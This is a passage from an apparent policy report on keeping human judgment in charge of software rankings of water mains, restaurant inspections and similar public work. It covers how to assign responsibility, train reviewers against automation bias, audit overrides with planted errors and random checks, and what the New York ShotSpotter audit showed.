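In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. They took much of the blame for the accident that followed, although the control panel had misled them.

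The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this case to explain what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. Green's criticism of human oversight, which uses the Detroit investigators as an example, rests on the same concern.

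An engineer who signs a ranked list is at high risk of taking blame that others should share, because her name is next to the water main that burst. A utility should name a decision-maker for every deferral, but this increases the risk unless it also records what everyone else is responsible for.

General policies often don't fully settle who is responsible for an AI ranking. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tells employees in its guidelines on generative AI that they are "ultimately responsible" for their work, including anything an AI model produced. That is reasonable for a letter, because the employee can read and rewrite every line, but nobody can do that with a ranking of 4,000 pipe sections. The city also gives duties to managers and to its technology department, which can revoke its approval of a tool that poses unacceptable risks.

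GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) gives public agencies a draft policy to complete, which includes defining prohibited uses. A similar template from the City of San José also has an agency define roles and responsibilities. A utility still has to fill these in for each ranking, for example like this:

| Who | What they may change | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The weights and the budget | Which harms count most, and how much work has to wait |
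| Director | Staff numbers and review time | Whether reviewers have the means to do the job |
| Chief engineer | The version of the model, after a test | The quality of the list in use |
| Records office | Incorrect or missing data | Known errors that it left uncorrected |
| Supplier | Nothing that moves an item, unless the utility agrees | Software faults and unannounced changes |
| Reviewer | An item's place in the list, with a reason | Her decision, given the facts and time she had |

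Suppose a reviewer leaves a main below the cut-off, and it bursts and turns out to be 40 years older than the file said. If the screen marked the date as a guess and she had time to ask about it, she should explain why she didn't. If the screen showed the guess as a fact, the records office and the chief engineer have more to explain. If the director gave her only 15 seconds for each main, the director has to answer for that. If an unannounced update had moved the main from 46th to 71st the week before, the supplier has to answer for the update.

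A list of responsibilities can do harm if it assigns people duties they can't carry out. For example, the line "the reviewer ensures that all data are accurate" would make one engineer answer for thousands of records she has never seen. To prevent this, the utility can list next to each duty the power, time and information the person has to carry it out. If any of these is missing, the duty belongs to whoever could provide what is missing. A newspaper could still print the engineer's name, but she would have a document to show the board.

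### Protecting staff who disagree

The Colorado county's managers encouraged staff to look at the score but didn't punish them for ignoring it, an approach worth copying. Staff also need to know what happens if they disagree with the software and turn out to be wrong.

A manager should judge an override by what the engineer knew when she made it. If a crew reported heavy corrosion and she moved the main up the list, she made a sensible decision even if the inspection finds sound pipe. If she gave no reason and happened to be right, the manager should still ask for one.

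Some objections concern the whole system. An engineer may notice that the ranking keeps missing leaks in one district, but the manager who bought the software may not want to hear it. The engineer needs someone else to tell, such as the utility's risk officer, who should reply in writing within a fixed time. Otherwise, the warning could go unanswered, as the inspection requests in Calgary did.

A reviewer should be able to say that she ran out of time without being penalized. If 60 items arrive and she can check only 40, she marks the other 20 "not reviewed". The director sees that number every week and has to decide whether to provide more staff or accept the risk. If the screen only lets her accept or change each item, she will probably accept the last 20 without reading them, and the record will wrongly show that she reviewed all 60.

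### Charlotte Water's framework

People who worry about what AI will do to their jobs may be slow to report its mistakes, or quick to dismiss it. Westerling (2026) reports in *WEFTEC 2026* that Angela Charles, the director of Charlotte Water in North Carolina, raised employees' concerns about AI at the water industry's annual WEFTEC conference in September 2026, during a panel on how 18 utility leaders are using the technology. Charlotte Water has responded with what an article in Water Online calls an employee-involved AI framework. Gleb Tsipursky, who wrote the article, thinks the framework's next test should be operational.

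A test of whether employees influence a ranking system could start before the purchase. Reviewers and crews would try the screen on 20 old cases, time themselves and list the facts they couldn't find. Six months after launch, managers would report which employee suggestions they had adopted and why they had turned down the others. If employees have made 30 suggestions and none has changed the screen, the staffing or the rules, their involvement has probably been a formality.

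*Building an AI-Empowered Water Workforce* sets out four principles for putting workers first when adopting AI, which other utilities can use as a starting point. The WEFTEC (2026) conference program lists it among the industry's recent resources.

### DC Water's governance plan

DC Water began by finding out what AI it already had. *From Data Chaos to AI Readiness* (Zerrini and Cooper, 2026) describes a four-month project that the utility started in September 2025. Departments such as operations, finance and customer service had been launching AI projects without a shared strategy or oversight, and the utility's data were fragmented and inconsistent.

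The project had four stages. Staff first listed the existing tools and their risks, then assessed the quality of the data and how well the utility governed it. Third, they asked each business unit what it needed from AI and defined limits on how AI could be used. Finally, they turned the findings into a plan. They counted more than 40 AI and data projects, some of them duplicates, and wrote the utility's first framework for governing AI and looking after its data.

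The innovation, technology, risk and personnel teams led the work together, and employees shaped it instead of leaving it to consultants. Including the risk and personnel teams seems wise, because a technology team can tell whether a ranking runs properly but may not know that the only person who reviews the list is about to retire.

The framework also defines who owns each set of data, who looks after it and who may use it, according to the Water Environment Federation's *DC Water AI Strategy and Data Roadmap*. For a pipe ranking, an engineer who finds a wrong installation date would then know whom to call, and that person would have the authority to correct it. The plan presents AI as support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

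These accounts describe a plan, so they can't show whether staff will make better decisions. DC Water still has to decide who is responsible for each tool, how much time they get and what they are permitted to do. It has also created a way to measure the return on its AI spending, which considers lower operating costs and higher productivity. The utility should also estimate the value of the mistakes reviewers catch, because that kind of calculation counts their hours as a cost, and cutting those hours would otherwise look like a saving.

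## Training staff to question the ranking

Having staff review a ranked list is worthwhile only if they can find its mistakes. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, a July 2026 column for water managers, Newton argues that utilities have to prepare operators to question a model's output. Training that only covers how to use the software won't prepare them to do this.

### What staff need to be able to do

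A reviewer needs five abilities, and a trainer can check each one with a short task. The examples use the fictional main on Elm Street.

| Ability | Task | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| State what the score predicts | Explain "12 in 100" to a resident | About 12 of every 100 mains like this one break within three years, and the break could be small or large |
| Name what the score leaves out | Give two reasons why the rank could be wrong | Nobody has inspected the pipe wall, and there are no leak records before 2004 |
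| Spot old or missing data | Find the weak facts in one file | The installation date is a guess, and a leak report came in after the last update |
| Override the ranking and record why | Take a main off the list in a training copy of the software | She picks the right code, attaches the evidence and finishes within two minutes |
| Work without the ranking | Choose five of 20 mains with the scores hidden | She uses past breaks and the likely harm, and can explain each choice |

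Staff who know what the score predicts are also less likely to distrust a good ranking. An engineer who thinks "91 out of 100" means a 91% chance of a break will stop trusting the ranking when most of the top mains survive the year. Inspectors similarly need to know what hit rate to expect, since even with a good ranking they will sometimes find several clean kitchens in a row.

Practicing overrides tests the procedure as well as the person, because the trainer can see which steps take too long.

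The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures that support AI literacy among their employees and others acting for them, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The standard in the table is higher, because each reviewer has to complete the tasks herself.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

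People seem to learn more from seeing software fail than from hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students in Berlin run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

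The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. Each group had about a dozen students, so this was roughly eight people against two. When the aid later missed another fault, the gap had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), presumably because the warned students had learned the same lesson from the earlier miss.

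The training made almost no difference to another kind of mistake. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed its advice. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, students saw wrong diagnoses in training instead. Afterwards they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch more closely for faults that set off no alarm. An engineer who has practiced finding wrong installation dates may likewise overlook a dangerous main that the software ranked too low. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the software performs.

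Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger experiment with 88 students and a similar simulation. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave both groups a wrong diagnosis at the end, only 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students kept checking nearly all the relevant readings even after their trust recovered.

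Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, six had skipped at least one of the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A log showing that an engineer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that she took in what it said. A trainer can ask her to write down the fact that decided the matter.

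These experiments tested students within hours of the failure, so they can't show whether the effect lasts for months. A utility that reviews its replacement plan once a year should probably hold the training just before the review. The experiments also focused on bad advice that students accepted, so they provide little evidence about whether the training made students reject good advice.

The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this, since some students still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. Training can reduce the number of bad ranks that staff accept, but a utility shouldn't rely on trained staff to catch them all.

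### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Newer trials have tested professionals who had already taken a course on AI. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

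Doctors whose AI suggestions included errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given correct suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the average loss on each was about 28 points. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

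So 20 hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing three good suggestions rather than believing three bad ones.

The 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that changed the display instead. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light color and an accuracy rating derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions, although the true gain could plausibly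 be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

A utility could try something similar by ranking its mains a second time by past breaks alone and marking those where the two lists disagree. This would take little work, but both lists would rely on the same records. If a clerk entered one break twice, both lists could rank that main too high, and it would not be marked.

Staff may also be poor judges of how well they use the software. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then diagnosed a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students, mostly those who started out weakest, and fell for 26. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They apparently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds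 but could not tell whether it had helped.

Every student attended the lecture, so the study can't show what effect the lecture had. It does suggest that a questionnaire asking staff how critically they use the ranking would reveal little, and that a trainer would learn more by counting the mistakes staff catch.

### Whether staff lose their own skill

Staff who work with a ranking for years may get worse at the job without it. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using software to spot adenomas in late 2021. The software was on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 experienced doctors performed without it.

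In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study wasn't randomized, and the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have been healthier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

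With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think the software may have been partly making up for a decline it had caused. Heavier workloads or different patients could produce the same pattern.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without the software, as the researchers suspect. If so, a manager could fix the problem faster than if the doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, presents that study's results as reassuring.

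The comparison with a water utility is loose. Colonoscopy is a visual task that these doctors had each done more than 2,000 times, while an engineer may review a replacement plan once a year. She may never have been good at predicting breaks without software, so she has little of that skill to lose. It is more important to protect her ability to read old work orders, judge the effects of a failure and find the foreman who knows the street. A new engineer who has only ever worked from a ranked list may never learn these skills.

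The last task in the table is a quick way to keep these skills up. Once a year, each engineer chooses five of 20 old mains with the scores hidden, and the trainer then reveals which ones broke. This takes an hour, at three minutes per main, and is also practice for days when the system is down. One round is weak evidence about an individual, but a steady decline in the whole team's results over several years would be a reason to worry.

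### How control rooms certify and drill their operators

Experienced control room operators still train for rare emergencies so that they stay good at handling them. In North America, the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time must pass an exam to get a certificate from NERC, then keep it valid with continuing education that includes simulated events.

NERC also requires operators' employers to list the tasks on which the grid's reliability depends, train operators for them and verify that each operator can do each one. When a task changes, employers have six months to check again. US nuclear plants are stricter, with licensed operators taking an operating test every year, partly in a simulator, and a written exam at least every two years.

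American states certify the operators of drinking-water plants and pipe networks. But the certification exams mostly cover how to run these systems safely, so passing one doesn't show that someone can find an error in a ranked list. The engineers who review a replacement plan may not hold an operator's certificate.

A city can borrow the method of checking people task by task without needing a national exam for reading restaurant rankings. The five abilities in the table can serve as the task list. A trainer watches each reviewer do each task and signs it off, which is better evidence of skill than an attendance sheet. The trainer repeats the check for any task affected by a new model version, screen or set of override codes. Until a reviewer can record an override without help, she works alongside a colleague who can.

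Control-room simulations are also useful because the trainer knows what went wrong and can show operators what they missed. Trainers can rarely do this with real pipe rankings, because it may take years to learn whether a ranking was right. A utility can plant errors in a ranking itself, so that the trainer knows what staff should find.

### A half-day exercise with 40 mains

The exercise uses an old list of 40 mains with five planted errors. The trainer builds it in a separate copy of the software so no false record can reach a real work order. She tells the engineers the list may contain mistakes, but not how many, because they would stop looking after the fifth if they knew.

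| Planted error | What the list shows | Evidence in the files | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pipe material | The main ranked 6th is cast iron | A repair photograph shows plastic pipe | Correct the record and ask for a new score |
| Missing hospital | If the main ranked 27th fails, 60 homes lose water | A map shows a new hospital on that main, with no second supply | Add the hospital and ask for a new score |
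| Duplicated record | The main ranked 9th has had four breaks | Two work orders have the same date, address and photograph | Count three breaks and ask for a new score |
| Outdated repair | The main ranked 4th has a temporary clamp | A later work order shows that a crew replaced the whole main in April | Take the main off the list |
| Wrong cut-off | The budget covers 15 mains | This year's budget sheet covers 12 | Move the cut-off and record which mains now have to wait |

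The missing hospital is probably the hardest to find, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and an engineer who checks only the mains above the cut-off won't open that file. It gives her practice with a problem the software didn't flag. The Berlin students needed this kind of practice separately from practice with wrong advice.

The list should also contain a few correct ranks that look odd. For example, a pipe from 1905 could be ranked 35th because it has never broken and serves only eight homes. An engineer who moves it up just because it is old has rejected a correct rank, since age alone was a poor guide in Syracuse.

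The morning starts with 20 minutes on what the score predicts. Each engineer then reviews the 40 mains alone, which takes two hours at three minutes each. After a 15-minute break, the group spends 45 minutes discussing the errors and the sound mains that people rejected. In the last 40 minutes, the engineers review ten new mains. For some groups, this second list should contain no errors, because engineers who have just seen the software fail five times may start to distrust everything, and an error-free list lets them find out whether they do.

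Four of the planted errors affect one main each, which leaves 36 sound mains on the main list. The trainer calculates:

score = share of the 5 errors caught − share of the 36 sound mains wrongly rejected

She counts an error as caught only if the engineer names it and points to the evidence. She doesn't count a request for more information about a sound main as a rejection, but she notes how often it happens, because on a real list each request would take up someone's time.

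| Engineer | Errors caught | Sound mains rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole list | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 36 (0%) | 0 |
| Checks carefully | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 74 |
| Distrusts nearly everything | 5 of 5 (100%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 50 |

If the trainer scored staff only on the errors they caught, an engineer who distrusts nearly every rank would score highest. On a real list, she would also reject half of the good ranks.

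Five errors are too few to grade anyone, because an engineer who catches 70% of such errors in the long run will still catch three or fewer in almost half of these exercises. Managers should therefore keep the scores out of appraisals, although a larger number of planted errors can also serve as an audit measure. An inspection office can run the same exercise with a closed restaurant, a missing complaint, a license entered twice, an old inspection date and the wrong number of visits.

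Adding up the results by type of error is more informative. If five of six engineers find the duplicated break but only one finds the hospital, the utility should change the screen before it sends anyone for more training. Showing hospitals, schools and dialysis centers next to each main would help engineers with every later list, including those who didn't take part in the exercise.

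## Auditing whether staff still decide

A half-day exercise shows how well engineers can check a list while a trainer watches. A utility also needs to know how they check it during routine work, whether their changes improve the list, and what the ranking misses. It can find out by logging decisions, planting some errors and carrying out a few randomly chosen inspections. Green's demand for evidence that staff can oversee a system applies after launch as well as before purchase.

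### A log entry for Elm Street

An auditor can check a decision only if she can see what the engineer saw. The table shows a hypothetical log entry for the Elm Street main, which an engineer took off the list because of the excavator accidents.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| List as shown | 46th; the budget covers 50; a copy of the whole list is on file | Which mains were just above and below |
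| Model version | Version 7, records through June 30, 2026 | Whether a later error came from the data or the model |
| First judgment | Medium, recorded before the score appeared | Whether the score changed her mind |
| Staff choice | Removed; the 51st main takes its place | Both halves of the swap |
| Reason | Wrong record, with links to two work orders | Whether the evidence supports the reason |
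| Time taken | 4 minutes; three work orders opened | Whether she had time to look |
| Decision-maker | Her name and the date | Whom to ask |
| Later outcome | Due October 2029 | Whether the main broke within three years |

The copy of the list should include the mains below the cut-off. If the utility keeps only its newest list, nobody in 2029 can tell which mains the engineer could have chosen in 2026. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping automatic logs is far too short, because the utility needs the entry for at least the whole period the prediction covers.

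The name in the log reliably shows who made a decision only if each person has their own account. If three engineers share a login, the log may attribute a decision to someone who was on vacation. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organizations examined didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

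Review time is weak evidence for a single item, since a file left open over lunch looks like a careful review, but it is more useful for spotting groups of very fast decisions. If someone approved 60 mains between 4:40 and 4:55, she averaged 15 seconds on each and can't have read the files. Before blaming her, a manager should check how many items she had to finish that day. Staff should know what the utility records and who can see it, because an engineer who thinks the log exists to find fault with her may leave files open to look busy.

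### Two utilities with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of ranks that staff changed, is the easiest figure to take from a log. Auditors can learn almost nothing from it alone about whether staff are still deciding.

Suppose two utilities each review 1,000 ranks and change 20, so both have an override rate of 2%. At the first, 25 ranks were wrong, and the engineers found 20 of those by reading the files. At the second, 200 ranks were wrong, but the engineers read no files and made their 20 changes because contractors phoned to ask for different streets. The first utility still has 5 wrong ranks, and the second could still have all 200.

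A high rate of changed ranks is also hard to interpret, because staff who change 30% of the ranks may be correcting bad records or following habits like those of Boston's restaurant inspectors. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it falls from 8% to 2% in the month after the supplier installs a new screen, someone should check whether the data improved or the new screen preselects "accept".

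First judgments help explain a low override rate. Suppose an engineer's first judgment differed from the software's estimate for 30 of 100 mains, but her final decision differed for only 2. She gave up her own view 28 times. That may have been wise, but the utility shouldn't tell residents that her independent judgment determined the list. If her first judgment had differed for only 3 mains, 2 overrides would be no cause for concern.

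### Following up on the changes

To find out whether overrides improve the list, the auditor picks some of the removed segments at random and sends a crew to inspect them. The engineers shouldn't pick the segments, because they might choose the ones they feel surest about.

The smaller the difference between the two hit rates, the more inspections the utility needs to detect it. In the earlier example, the engineers whose knowledge helped had a hit rate of 50% for segments they added and 10% for segments they removed. Inspecting about 20 segments of each kind would give the utility an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The engineers who made the list worse had rates of 25% and 40%, and the same chance of detecting that difference would require about 150 inspections of each kind. At 20 swaps a round, that would take seven or eight rounds, even if crews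 inspected every removed segment.

A small utility may therefore never find out whether a modest number of overrides helps or hurts. It should report that uncertainty rather than treat one good year as proof. An inspection office that makes hundreds of swaps a year can find out much sooner.

Comparing teams can reveal problems that a total hides, but their override rates aren't directly comparable. Engineers in one district may change more ranks simply because its records are worse. It is fairer to give both teams the same test. Suppose the engineers responsible for East and West each review a list with the same 20 planted errors. East's engineers catch 16 and West's catch 8. The combined rate of 60% hides that West's engineers miss more than half. If the two teams were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

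The auditor should then look for the cause. West's engineers may have twice as many files to read in the same afternoon, or they may have joined after the last training day. She should also compare how many sound items each team rejected, in case East's engineers caught more errors by distrusting everything.

### How many planted errors are enough

An auditor can plant errors in the real review queue of a slow process, such as the yearly replacement plan, instead of in a training copy. The auditor keeps a private list of the errors and corrects any that staff miss before anyone assigns work. Staff should know that the utility does this, but not when. The auditor shouldn't plant errors in emergency work, because forgetting to correct one could send a crew to the wrong place.

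Suppose the engineers catch 12 of 20 planted errors during the year. That is 60%, but with a different 20 errors they might have caught 9 or 15. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible catch rates:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors that staff caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If staff catch 12 of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%, which is roughly half as wide.

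Whether 20 errors are enough depends on what the audit is meant to show. In the earlier example about wrongly closed requests, review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 20% of the mistakes. The whole interval of 39% to 78% is above that, so 20 errors would be enough to justify review for a similar decision. They wouldn't be enough to tell the council that staff catch most mistakes, because the true rate could be below half. Even catching 60 of 100 errors would only just support that claim.

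The interval is valid only if each planted error is a separate test. If 15 of the 20 are duplicated repair records, the result mostly measures how well staff spot duplicates. If six engineers review the same 20 errors, the utility has 120 answers but can't treat the result as though it had planted 120 errors.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, since whoever invents them knows what to look for. It is better to copy mistakes that staff or crews discovered in earlier years, including ones everybody missed at the time. Planting too many is also a problem, because engineers will read more carefully than they normally do if one file in five contains an obvious mistake.

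The same audit should measure how often staff reject sound ranks. The auditor checks 100 ordinary items thoroughly, confirms that their ranks are sound and leaves them in the queue. If staff reject 6 of those ranks, the interval for the true rejection rate is about 3% to 12%, or about 30 to 120 of every 1,000 sound ranks.

### The pipes nobody inspected

Planted errors test the reviewers, but they can't show which real defects the ranking has placed too low, because the utility learns the condition of only those pipes that earlier decisions selected for inspection. Statisticians call this problem selective outcomes or selective labels.

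The example with 1,000 segments shows how this can mislead a model. Suppose East and West each have 500 segments and 50 serious defects, so their pipes are equally bad. The ranking sends 75 inspections to East and 25 to West. Crews find defects in 40% of the segments they inspect in each area, which gives 30 in East and 10 in West. If the database treats every uninspected segment as sound, the recorded defect rate is 6% in East and 2% in West. East looks three times as bad only because crews inspected three times as many of its segments.

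A model retrained on this database will rate West as safer and may send even fewer inspections there. West's recorded rate then falls further. Meanwhile the hit rate can stay at 40%, so a manager who watches only that figure will think the ranking is working well.

The database should at least distinguish segments that were inspected and found sound from those that were never inspected. Leaving the uninspected segments out of the training data avoids counting them as sound, but the model then learns only from segments that an earlier ranking or an engineer considered risky, and it may do badly on the rest.

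Rotterdam had this problem with a tool that selected welfare recipients for a renewed investigation into whether they were entitled to their benefits. The city had trained the model only on recipients it had already reinvestigated, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. It could know who had broken the rules only where it had investigated, so using data on all recipients, which the article suggests would have been more correct, wouldn't have supplied the missing results. To get those, the city would have needed to investigate some people chosen at random.

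That is a serious step when the people chosen have given no reason for suspicion. Inspecting a random pipe doesn't raise this objection, and a random restaurant inspection is usually a small burden.

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, examined the tool in *Gekleurde technologie* (2021). The auditors warned that the model might be biased because it used low literacy, which can stand in for other characteristics. They also found that Rotterdam didn't evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, so the city couldn't have known whether the tool was worth those risks. The city stopped using the tool.

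Selective outcomes affect data on water main breaks less than data on hidden defects, because a burst main usually gets reported however it was ranked. But if a utility replaces the 50 riskiest mains, it leaves a gap in the data, because the old pipes can no longer break. A model trained without records of the replacements could then rate old mains with many past breaks as safe. The utility should record the date of each replacement and stop counting the old pipe's results from that day. While the street is open, crews can also cut out a piece of the old pipe and examine the wall, which gives some idea of whether it needed replacing.

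### The price of random checks

A random check is an inspection chosen by lot, whatever the item's rank. In the running example, the 900 segments below the cut-off contain 60 serious defects, a rate of 6.7%. The utility doesn't know that rate, and a few random checks may leave it not much wiser:

| Random checks among the 900 | Defects it expects to find | Chance of finding none | Highest rate still plausible if it finds none |
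|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 50% | 26% |
| 30 | 2 | 13% | 10% |
| 50 | 3.3 | 3% | 6% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 3% |

The third column is the chance that a segment is sound, raised to the power of the number of checks, so for 10 checks it is 0.933¹⁰. The last column gives the defect rate at which the checks would find no defects only 5% of the time. A manager whose ten checks find nothing can't conclude that the ranking misses very little, because more than 230 of the 900 segments could have serious defects without making that result surprising.

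Random checks will probably find fewer defects than the inspections they replace. In the earlier example, the lowest-ranked segments in the top 100 had a hit rate of 25%. If the utility gives ten of those slots to random checks, it gives up 2.5 defects on average and finds 0.7, so it finds about two fewer defects that year. With 30 random checks, it would find at least five or six fewer than the usual 40. The missed defects stay in the ground for another year, and the board should know this before it approves the checks.

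Ten checks a year is probably a reasonable start for this utility. That gives 30 results after three years and 50 after five, but the utility can combine them only if the condition of the pipes hasn't changed much. It could also look for a cheaper inspection method, such as a leak survey that covers many segments in a day. Such a survey finds fewer defects, so some checks still need the full inspection.

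Restaurant inspectors can learn much faster. If an office with 70 routine visits a day chooses three of them at random, or about 4%, it gets 750 results in a year of 250 working days, enough to compare neighborhoods and types of restaurant.

The lottery can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose 60 of the 900 segments serve hospitals or have no backup. The utility could check 10 of those and 20 of the other 840. If it finds one defect in each sample, it estimates 6 defects among the 60 and 42 among the 840, or 48 in total. It has to estimate each group separately, because applying 2 in 30 to all 900 segments would give 60. The estimate is very uncertain, since it rests on two defects.

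Staff shouldn't be able to swap a random check for one that looks more promising, because the sample would no longer be random. If a restaurant has closed, its replacement should come from the same draw. Someone who doesn't run the ranking should make the draw and save the full result. Inspectors shouldn't know which visits are random, because they might look less carefully in a kitchen they assume is clean.

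### Gunshot alerts reviewed in under a minute

Outside auditors have rarely had measures like these. A 2024 audit of New York City's gunshot detectors comes closest to testing a system with human review. The detectors raise alarms rather than rank work, but people check the software's output before police act on it.

Sensors around the city pick up a suspected shot. Employees of the supplier, ShotSpotter, then confirm or change the software's classification, in a review designed to take less than 60 seconds. They dismiss most of the sounds and send the rest to the police. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, the contract required ShotSpotter to reach 90% on this measure:

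performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, which gave a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90% (270 out of 300) without detecting any more shootings.

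The measure also affects the human review. The company's score falls when a reviewer dismisses a real shot and rises when a reviewer reports a firecracker as gunfire, so when in doubt, it is safer for the company to send the alert. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller's office later described this as a significant incentive to over-report. A city would create the same problem with a pipe ranking if it paid the supplier by how many broken mains had been on the list and didn't limit the list's length.

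The auditors compared the alerts with what officers found at the scene. In the months they sampled in 2022 and 2023, officers confirmed a shooting for only 8% to 20% of alerts. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and couldn't settle the other 771. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they didn't confirm, or twice that if two officers went to each.

The police department said this was the wrong measure because alerts bring officers to victims faster and some unconfirmed alerts may later turn out to be shootings. The auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. The department could be right about the unconfirmed alerts, but it didn't track what happened to alerts after the first visit. Between 13% and 95% of the alerts in June were correct, depending on how many of the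 unsettled ones were real shootings. The city had paid more than $45 million for the system by then and couldn't say where in that range the true figure was.

The police learn of a shooting the sensors missed only when somebody calls 911 or a patrol notices it. If neither happens, the shooting isn't counted in the formula, just as a pipe defect below the cut-off isn't in the utility's records.

### Findings of other public auditors

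Other audits have mostly examined whether governments know what software they use and have rules for it. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed four state agencies in 2025, including the transportation and motor vehicle departments. He found that they had no formal requirements for human oversight of AI and hadn't periodically reviewed whether their systems were reliable and unbiased, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Employees may still have checked the output carefully, but their agencies didn't require it and had no way to know whether they did.

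Separately from the city comptroller's work on gunshot alerts, DiNapoli's office has audited New York City's AI governance. In August 2026, he reported that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations from 2023. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city still hasn't set up procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary and that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools.

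DiNapoli also found no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI. A mayor's order had called for one in November 2019, including a way to investigate complaints from people who thought an algorithm had harmed them. The order is reprinted in the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's directory of tools. The city council has since required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions for the office, but City Hall had announced nothing further by late August.

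Complaints would be a useful source for audits. A restaurant owner who is inspected three times in a year because her license is in the database twice will notice the error before any auditor does.

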